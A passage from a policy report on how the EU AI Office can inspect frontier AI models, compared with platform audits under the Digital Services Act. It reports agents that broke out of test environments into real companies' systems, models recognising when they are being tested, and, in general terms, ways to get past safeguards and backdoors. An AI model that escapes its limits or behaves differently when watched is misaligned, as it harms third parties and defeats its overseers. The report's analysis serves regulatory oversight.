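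Access may include any of these, but in each case it must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. Whether a demand meets this test of proportionality depends on how well the science can justify it. A developer asked for its model's weights will presumably ask why access through an API would not be enough, and the answer depends on what each level of access can reveal.

### Who carries out the tests

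Platforms choose their own auditors under the DSA, but the Commission chooses the evaluator under Article 92 of the AI Act, and the developer can only comment on the choice. The Commission can issue an open call, keep a standing list of approved experts to draw on without a new selection, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use ordinary public procurement.

To judge experts' independence, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It must also consider their earlier evaluations for the Commission and their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout the appointment and maintain security protocols for confidential information.

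The rule on contracts could exclude some of the best candidates. Few organisations have tested frontier models in depth, and many of those did so under agreements with developers, because developers controlled access. The regulation only requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint a laboratory that had tested a rival developer's model six months earlier if it judged the risk of bias to be small. If the Commission is too strict in the first few evaluations, it may have to rely on experts who have never worked with a frontier model. If it is too lenient, critics could compare the result with the platform audits.

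A developer can object to an expert who lacks the required expertise or independence, but the objection leads to dismissal only if the developer proves the defect "manifestly and unequivocally". The Commission can also end an appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence or the expert fails to protect confidential information. An expert who reaches an unwelcome conclusion therefore has much better protection than an auditor whose contract depends on the platform. The prospect of more work from the Commission is still an incentive, which may be why earlier appointments are a factor in assessing independence.

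### Inspecting premises, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain nothing like the DSA's power to inspect premises. Under Article 69 of the DSA (Prighter edition), officials may enter any of the platform's premises, land or vehicles, examine and copy its records, seal rooms, and question any member of staff. They can demand explanations of its algorithms on the spot. If the company resists, the member state must help, with the police if necessary. A national court may check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but it may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

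Without the power to inspect on site, the AI Office can find out less. An official who can only request documents has to know roughly what to ask for. Inspectors on site can find an internal message in which an engineer reported a worrying test result, and question the engineer the same day. Access to hosting infrastructure under the Implementing Regulation is for evaluating the model and does not include a right to search the company's records.

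The lack of a power to inspect premises may matter less in practice than in law, because several of the leading developers train their models and employ most of their researchers in the United States, where EU officials could not force entry. But staff at a developer's European office may still be able to open the company's central files, and the DSA lets inspectors examine records on any storage medium.

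The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced a power in July 2026 to inspect AI systems, but not models. It made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of systems. The first contains systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions such as products under EU safety law and certain systems of police forces and banks. The second contains AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT appears to belong to both groups, since OpenAI builds it on its own models and the Commission has designated it as a search engine.

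The Office now has powers over these systems close to those in the DSA. Under *Article 75a*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can enter a company's business premises in the EU, copy data, seal rooms and question staff. It can also order the company to give access to a system, explain it and retain documents. The Omnibus adds daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. While the member states were still negotiating the text, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers to those in competition law, where officials carry out unannounced searches. The public can help start a case through the Office's complaints tool, which covers AI systems built into very large platforms, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reported.

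An inspection of a product could produce evidence about the model inside it. The Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the rules on models. Officials who searched a developer's Dublin office while investigating its chatbot might find test reports on the underlying model. The developer would probably object that the Office had used a power over products to investigate a model, and no court has yet ruled on this. The search would also have to be based on a duty that applies to the product, such as the ban on certain manipulative practices, so a suspicion that the model could help someone build a weapon would not be enough by itself.

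The Omnibus makes a large platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and yearly audit under the DSA the "first point of entry" for AI inside the platform. This wording is in the recitals, which explain the law but do not bind in the way its articles do. The Office can still investigate afterwards. Starting with the DSA procedures increases reliance on the audits at a time when auditors often decline to judge algorithms or to assess the core duties on systemic risk.

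Under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Staff can still share what they have learned about methods. But if ECAT found a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT's search function during a DSA case, the AI Office could not rely on those findings against OpenAI without OpenAI's consent. It would have to request the information again under its own powers.

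### The dispute over timing

The AI Act is ambiguous about whether the AI Office may inspect a frontier model before release. Article 2(8), the research exemption, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception, reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that its unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, and that Article 92 gives the Office no right to test it.

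The European Commission takes a broader view in its published answers on general-purpose models. It accepts the exemption "as a general matter", but holds that some duties apply while a company is developing a model it intends to market. It gives three examples. The developer must notify the Commission once it knows that the model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. It must document how it trained and tested the model. Article 55 also requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development as well as its use. The AI Office therefore expects talks with developers to start early in development. When the Commission's answers quote the definition of a general-purpose model, they omit the exception at its end, which is the part most helpful to a developer.

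The notification duty is good evidence for the Commission's reading. It applies to a model that has not yet crossed the threshold, so at least some models in training must count as general-purpose AI models under the Act. If the exception excluded every unreleased model, the duty to notify early would never apply.

Even if a company has duties while it develops a model, the Office may not be able to enforce them until release. The Commission could wait until the model is out, then ask how the company assessed the risks beforehand and fine it if the work was poor. On that reading, the duties apply during development, but inspectors see the model only after its release. The Commission seems to expect to intervene earlier, because its implementing regulation includes a power to keep a model off the market by interim measures. But an implementing regulation cannot widen the scope of the Act.

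The question is more urgent because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months, to write software or carry out research, before selling access to it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act covers such use. It sets out four readings of the Act's scope rules that would include internally deployed models, then considers objections based on the research exemption in Article 2(8) and a separate exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). It presents these readings as options for the Commission and developers, not as settled law.

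The Act's recitals support the broader readings to some extent. As the Commission summarises recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The research exemption is also narrow, covering only models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that also writes the company's commercial software, and that the company plans to sell, would not easily qualify.

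Geography is a more serious obstacle. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, including the company's own use, "in the Union". If OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco use an unreleased model, it is hard to say that the company has put it into service in the EU. The broader reading is more convincing where a company gives the model to staff in Dublin, Paris or elsewhere in the EU, but a company could avoid this by limiting early access to offices outside the EU.

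### The first test: the incidents of summer 2026

The dispute gained practical importance within weeks of the new powers taking effect. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and entered other systems.

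By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers responded that the research exemption excludes such testing from the AI Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

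The exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so how much it helps the companies depends on which model they were testing. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the exemption did not apply, and the provider's duties to manage systemic risk and report serious incidents applied in full. The Commission would have a harder case if the model was unreleased. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a separate episode in which a research model gained limited internet access, after which OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. If no customer in the EU could use the research model, OpenAI could invoke both the exemption and the definition.

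The Commission could also argue that the agents entered real companies' systems, and that the final sentence of Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Both developers could say that they had planned a simulation and that its failure was an accident. A company that deliberately tested its agent on real systems would then fall under the Act, while one that did so through carelessness might not, which would be a somewhat uncomfortable result for the Commission.

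The missing powers matter in a case like this because the best evidence is the test logs, the configuration of the test environment and the messages staff exchanged when they noticed the problem. The Office can request all of these under Article 91 and can fine a company for an incomplete answer, but it cannot order the company to preserve them, search for them on site, or question a contractor that helped to run the tests. Its investigators therefore have weaker powers to gather evidence than the DSA team had with X.

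The Commission can already use Articles 91 to 93 before it opens formal proceedings, so opening them would make a fine possible but add no investigative powers. The Commission could also evaluate the model under Article 92. Inspectors could then test whether the same model still behaves recklessly in a simulated network, but they would have to reconstruct the events of the summer from records.

### Staff and workload

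The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to allocate the AI Office "adequate resources", and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it gives no number and does not change the EU's budget procedure. The think tank Pour Demain estimates that 160 staff will be needed by 2030. That is slightly more than the Office's present total of more than 140, but roughly four times the 40 or so people in its AI safety unit.

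The AI Office cannot charge model developers a yearly fee like the one platforms pay for DSA supervision. It can recover its costs from operators of AI systems that break the rules, but only after it has proved a breach. Hiring for model evaluations therefore has to compete with other spending in the EU budget.

Forty specialists may be too few, even though few companies develop the most advanced models, because each company can release several models a year and the Office has to follow all of them through notifications, risk reports, incident reports and regular talks. The Omnibus added work that has little to do with frontier models. The Office now supervises AI systems in the designated platforms and search engines, and handles complaints about them. When a national authority asks it to act against a company, it has four months to reply. It is also responsible for checking some high-risk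 systems before they go on sale, although certified bodies will carry out the tests.

Outside experts can take on part of this work by designing and running the tests, and the standing list should help the Office appoint them faster. Officials must still decide which model to evaluate, specify the access, judge whether the experts are independent, and defend the result in court against the developer, which knows its model best. A single contested evaluation could occupy much of a 40-person unit while the same companies keep releasing new models.

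## Can an inspector see the harm before a model is released?

An inspector can see some harms before release, mainly those that consist of the model's own output, such as a sexualised picture of a real person. If the harm also requires a criminal and a victim, tests show only what the model could contribute, and the inspector has to estimate the rest. Platform auditors have an advantage because millions of people already use the systems they examine, but even they struggle to prove how a feed affects its readers.

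### What a platform auditor can count

A platform auditor can sample what users see, through simulated accounts or the platform's own records, and use complaints and news reports to decide where to look. In a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the European Commission pointed to millions of advertisements that had generated billions of views in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It could also compare Meta's first four yearly risk reports, and it alleges that the risk stayed largely unchanged over that period.

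Sampling works well when harmful material is fairly common. Suppose an auditor collects 100,000 recommendations and classifies 2,000 of them, or 2%, as harmful. If every recommendation were an independent draw, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100,000), or about 0.09 percentage points. The true rate would probably lie between 1.9% and 2.1%.

But recommendations to the same account are not independent. An account that lingers on one video about dieting will be shown more dieting videos, so an auditor learns less from its next recommendation than from a recommendation to a new account. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of recommendations per account and ρ measures how alike an account's recommendations are, from 0 (no more alike than recommendations to different accounts) to 1 (each account's recommendations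 are all harmful or all harmless).

With 1,000 accounts, 100 recommendations each and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 100,000 recommendations give as much information as about 9,200 independent ones, and the range widens to 1.7% to 2.3%. If the auditor instead runs 100 accounts and collects 1,000 recommendations from each, the range is 1.1% to 2.9%. Either result would still be useful to a regulator, but adding accounts improves the estimate far more than collecting more recommendations from each account.

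The average also doesn't show how harmful videos are spread across accounts. A rate of 2% might mean that everyone occasionally sees a harmful video, or that one account in fifty sees almost nothing else. An auditor looking for "rabbit holes" therefore has to report the spread as well as the average.

### From capability to damage

An evaluator of an unreleased model has no ordinary users to sample. For many of the gravest risks, such as an attack on a hospital's computer network, the evaluator has to reason through a chain of conditions that must all hold before anyone is harmed.

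To cause harm, a model must first have the capability. Evaluators can build a copy of a typical network, let the model work on it as an agent, and record whether it finds a flaw and gets in. They also need to know what an attacker could do without the model, because a model that repeats a public manual adds little danger. It is a difficult scientific problem to determine whether such tests measure capability accurately.

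Next, the safeguards must fail. The released product may refuse the request, or a monitoring system may detect the attempt and suspend the account. Evaluators can also test the safeguards by trying to trick the model into helping. The results apply only to the safeguards as they were when tested, and developers often keep adjusting them before and after release.

Somebody must then want to attack a hospital and have the skill, money and patience to use what the model provides. No test of the model can reveal how many such people there are, so the evaluator has to rely on police and intelligence reports, or on the developer's records of how people misused its earlier models.

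Finally, the attack must do damage, which depends on whether the hospital keeps backups, how fast its staff notice the intrusion and whether they can treat patients without the network. The model may reduce the damage if the hospital's engineers use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertain the result is. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use the model for such an attack, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and 2% of those succeed only because of the model's help. That makes one additional successful attack a year (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02). If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the answer ranges from one attack in 27 years to 27 attacks a year. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the estimate could still easily be six or seven times too high or too low. Uncertainty about the severity of each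 attack would add to this.

The AI Office can request measures against a systemic risk if it has a "serious and substantiated concern", so it doesn't have to settle on a number. It might be enough to show that the model can break into realistic networks and that testers easily got around its safeguards. The developer would probably reply that few people would try, or that existing tools are just as good, and the Office would have to answer with evidence from outside the model.

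Some harms involve a shorter chain of events. In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents entered real companies' systems during tests, though no human intended an attack. Such damage can occur before release, and the developer's logs may record it.

### What a clean test result proves

If testers give a model 1,000 requests that it ought to refuse and it refuses them all, its true failure rate could still be above zero. A model that failed at random in 0.3% of cases would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of passing 1,000 independent tests. Statisticians therefore give 0.3% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, when a model passes every test, this bound is three divided by the number of tests.

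A popular model may handle 100 million requests a day. If all of them resembled the test requests, an upper bound of 0.3% would allow for up to 300,000 failures a day. The actual number might be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate the test could not rule out. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. They could automate that many short questions, but not that many tests in which an agent works for several hours.

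Most real requests are harmless, so the number of dangerous failures would normally be much smaller than this calculation suggests. But people who send dangerous requests rephrase them, retry and share what works. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 37% chance of passing the whole test, and a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Once a user finds a reliable trick, they and others can repeat it.

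Evaluators can search for failures in the same way. A single success proves that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often users will find it. If the search turns up nothing, evaluators know only that this team did not succeed in the time available. Independence is again a problem, because 1,000 requests that rephrase the same 50 questions provide much less evidence than 1,000 different ones.

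Releasing the model to a limited group first partly solves this problem. One million monitored uses without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to three in a million, or 300 failures a day at full scale. This works for mistakes that ordinary users run into, if the monitoring would catch them. A limited release is less informative about deliberate misuse when the developer screens its early customers, because screening is meant to exclude the people most likely to attempt it.

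### Platform harms are hard to prove too

An auditor can count how often a feed shows hostile political posts, but researchers use experiments to test whether those posts make people more hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one on X during the 2024 US election campaign, without the company's cooperation, and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

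The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and could reorder it within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. One experiment, with 727 participants, tested the effect of moving flagged posts down the feed, and the other, with 529, tested the effect of adding more. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order. After three days without intervention, the treatment groups saw altered feeds for a week.

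Participants who had seen fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer afterwards than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. The 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be very small. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

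Longer and larger experiments have had mixed results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants may have seen unaltered feeds on their phones, which would make the measured effects smaller.

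In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, but their hostility towards the other party did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow afterwards.

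Because of this asymmetry, a test of a feed can miss harm. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. A regulator might have concluded that the algorithm was harmless, but the test could not detect any effect that had already become permanent.

None of these experiments measured votes. A platform can call a two-degree effect trivial, and a critic can reply that it would apply to millions of people. The EU's DSA avoids part of this dispute because Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable negative effects". The AI Office will also have to argue from foreseeable effects when it examines an unreleased model, but it won't have the record of exposure that makes such an argument persuasive.

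### A duty to assess risks before launch

The DSA requires platforms to assess critical new functions before launch, so the assessment deals with harms that have not happened yet. Platforms must also send the Commission their report before launch, and the Commission enforced this rule against TikTok in 2024.

In April of that year TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok did not provide it, and on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. Two days later TikTok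 suspended the programme voluntarily.

In August the company made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission closed the case 105 days after opening it (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). TikTok did not admit breaking the law, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*.

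The Commission could open the case without measuring addiction, because a required report was missing and the design alone made harm plausible. A scheme that pays people to watch videos will probably lead some of them to watch too many. This case is the most encouraging platform precedent for inspecting AI models before release. The AI Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks, and an inspector can establish that an assessment is missing or superficial without observing any damage.

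The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. The Commission acted after the programme had launched publicly in two countries, whereas outsiders may see no sign of a new model that its developer uses only internally. Officials could also understand the rewards programme from a description. They could not learn from a description of a frontier model's architecture and training data whether it can break into a hospital network, because even the developer has to run tests to find out.

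### Grok, where outsiders could count the harm

Deployed chatbots are much closer to what platform auditors already know, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, is the clearest case. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January, as The Independent reported.

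The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced in that period. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and estimated from this that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. The New York Times (2026) separately used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand.

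The estimate for children is based on few cases, so it is less precise than the estimate for all sexualised images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging a person's age or whether an image is sexualised could widen it. Still, even the low end of this range is large, and no one needed an experiment on users to show harm, because the images themselves harmed the people in the photographs.

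X could have found this problem before launch by having a tester ask Grok to undress consenting adults in photographs. The rate among real requests was 65%, so even a small trial would have exposed it. The rate for images of children was about 0.5%, so 1,000 random requests would have produced about five cases on average.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. It is also examining whether X was required to give the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok, the same duty as in the TikTok Lite case (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

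*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X's three yearly risk reports never assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the DSA required X to include Grok, whether it is part of X's service or a related system. The investigation was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened, although the outside researchers had collected their sample in days.

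### ChatGPT, whose conversations are private

ChatGPT will be harder to audit than Grok, because most of its answers go only to the user who asked. Grok posted its images on X, where journalists and campaigners could collect them. If a private chatbot gave thousands of teenagers dangerous advice about dieting, outsiders would learn of it from individual complaints, and only the company could count the cases.

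The DSA will give outsiders some help starting in January 2027, the European Commission's deadline for ChatGPT to meet the duties of a very large search engine. Vetted researchers will then be able to request data from OpenAI. Because OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT in Europe, it must also publish an archive of the advertisements.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. Under a narrow reading, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT selects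 and cites websites without assessing how it responds to a lonely user.

Even under a narrow reading, platform auditors would have plenty to do. They could use simulated users to ask ChatGPT about an election in several languages, repeat the questions over weeks, and record its errors and the news sites it cites. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news publishers. An auditor could use almost the same approach to study ChatGPT.

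Much of this testing could also take place before release. A developer can ask an unreleased model the same election questions, and can use records from the model's predecessor to see what people are likely to ask. But it cannot observe in advance how millions of people will respond to the answers, or how their habits will change after months of use.

### Which AI harms resemble platform harms

The AI harms most like those studied in platform audits appear in the model's output, occur often and affect ordinary users. Before release, an inspector can estimate how often these harms will occur, then check the estimate against real use later.

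| AI harm | What an inspector can observe before release | What becomes observable after release |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of real people | Whether the tool makes them on request | How many it makes, from public posts or company records |
| False answers about elections | Error rate on prepared questions | Error rate in real conversations; the effect on votes remains disputed |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Design features and reactions in short trials | Long-term use and complaints; cause and effect remain disputed |
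| Help with a cyberattack or a weapon | Capability and strength of safeguards | Attempts in company records; attacks, which investigators may be unable to link to the model |
| An agent that breaks out of its assigned limits | Behaviour in simulations and incidents during internal use | Incidents at customers, if somebody notices and reports them |

Emotional dependence on chatbots resembles addiction to feeds, and its cause is similarly hard to prove. Researchers could randomly assign different versions of a chatbot, as they did with feeds on X, but they would need months and many volunteers. A short trial before release would miss any effect that builds up slowly. The Commission's approach to TikTok Lite seems the most promising here, because the Commission can ask whether the company considered an obvious risk and what it did about it.

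Help with a cyberattack or a weapon is very different from a harmful feed. A few determined people may cause all of the damage, so a low average failure rate is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a regulator that waits for a reliable sample of real cases must let attacks happen first. Before release, the inspector can test only the model's capability and its safeguards.

An agent that breaks out of its limits is also hard to detect before release, because it may behave well in thousands of simulations and badly in the one environment that differs from them. Developers' own use of a model can supply evidence before release, and an inspector would learn more about this harm from logs of that use than from any sample of the agent's answers to the public. But only the developer holds those logs, and the research exemption may limit what the AI Office can demand.

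## How much access does an inspector need, and why are model weights a special case?

The access an inspector needs depends on the claim being tested. An ordinary interface may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. To get good evidence that it can't, an inspector needs versions without safeguards and, for the most serious risks, a view of the model's internal states and the right to train it further. Platform auditors can often manage without access to the model, because a feed's behaviour depends on live user data. With a frontier model, inspection access is itself a security risk, because the weights are the whole product and anyone who steals a copy can run it and remove its safeguards.

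### What each level of access reveals

An inspector who has only the public product tests the model and its safeguards together. If the product refuses to write an attack program, the inspector can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that request limits may also prevent the inspector from collecting a large enough sample. A single working attack program would still prove that the model has the skill.

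Before release, a developer can give inspectors an interface without safeguards by switching off the filters that screen requests and answers and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that was not trained to refuse. It can also show them the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer. Inspectors can then usually distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. But this is still black-box testing, and the result depends on how well they prompt the model. They can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

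Access to internal states makes some rare behaviour much easier to measure. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.3. It will produce the whole answer about six times in a million attempts (0.3^10). A tester who sees only outputs needs roughly 500,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying ten numbers. This method works only if the tester can write down the answer in advance. The tester still has to let an agent attempt tasks such as breaking into a network, which can be done in too many ways to list.

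With full white-box access, testers can also use gradients, which show how a small change in the input or in an internal state would alter the output. Testers can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and they can also look for internal patterns associated with lying or with recognising a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for such patterns in its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour tests, the readings linked awareness of being in a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Answers alone might not have revealed this. However, cheema found little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers know that the test results may be distorted but can't correct for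 it.

An inspector gets the best evidence about a model's limits by being allowed to train it further. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a task without removing the ability, and further training on suitable examples can then get the model to do the task. If it still fails after a serious attempt, the inspector has much stronger grounds for believing that it can't do the task, though how strong depends on the quality of the examples and the effort. The developer can run this training on its own servers, so the inspector doesn't need to hold the weights.

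Testing one model can't show what else the company is doing, so an inspector also needs records and interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists possible sources in an appendix, from logs of computing use and incident reports to board minutes, approval emails and casual conversations with employees. These can reveal that a company uses a riskier model internally than the one it submitted, reported only its favourable test results, or relaxed a filter after the test. They won't reveal what staff never wrote down and don't mention to the inspector.

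Researchers draw the boundaries between these levels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box access, the partial view between black-box and white-box. A regulator that ordered only "grey-box access" could face a dispute over what the order covered, so it would do better to list each item it wants.

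### From "insufficient" to "appropriate"

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests measure how the system will actually behave, work for any type of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

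Researchers have since focused on matching the level of access to the decision being made. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Based on their own reading of the Code, Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large gains in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

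The case for examining a model's internals is stronger now that some models recognise when they are being tested. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its behaviour. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an inspector would not have before release.

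### Why platform auditors can often manage without the model

A recommender's weights only turn data about users and videos into predictions, so an inspector who had the weights but no data would have nothing to rank. To reproduce one person's feed, the inspector would need that person's viewing history, the videos available at that moment and other users' recent reactions to them, all of which change by the hour. Testing the running service with simulated accounts is far easier, and an auditor appointed under the DSA can also use the platform's own test environment.

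Simulated accounts can't reproduce the years of viewing that shape a real person's feed. To learn how many teenagers are shown one dieting video after another, an auditor needs real users' records, and privacy is the main obstacle to getting them. A viewing history can reveal an illness, a sexual orientation or a political opinion. Deleting users' names offers limited protection, because few people have watched the same few dozen videos. The platform could release only averages, but these would hide any long runs of similar videos in individual feeds.

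Article 40 of the DSA deals with this partly by vetting researchers, who must show that they can keep personal data secure. Researchers can also ask users for consent. Piccardi and colleagues used volunteers for their experiment on X, so they didn't need the company's records. But volunteers may use the platform differently from other users, and children, whose feeds worry regulators most, can't simply sign up.

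Privacy is a smaller obstacle before a frontier model is released, because the model has no public users yet. Inspectors may still see personal data in the training data or in logs of employees' use, but the sensitive object is mainly the model itself.

### What a thief could do with the weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole a copy and had enough chips could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring and train away its refusals. The developer could not suspend the thief's account or take back the copy. A stolen recommendation algorithm would mainly help a competitor and lose much of its value as its data went out of date.

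Inspectors can leak valuable information even if they never hold the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used a model's token probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and warn that activations and gradients could help an attacker recover parameters. An evaluator's notes on how to defeat the safeguards would also be useful to criminals. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely, and think measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, personnel screening and records of who opened which file, can probably control the risk.

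Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, METR saw attackers probe its systems and try and fail to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

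The model under test is also a hazard. Anthropic set security requirements for outside evaluators after Claude models broke into real systems during tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. An evaluator that runs an agent on its own poorly isolated network could cause the same kind of accident.

Much of the theft risk depends on where the weights are kept. Six inspectors working inside a developer's secure systems add a little to the risk that its own employees already create. Giving copies to six outside laboratories would add far more, because a thief would only have to break into the least secure one. The AI Office can legally demand access to weights, but it would be wise to examine them on the developer's servers whenever it can.

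### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

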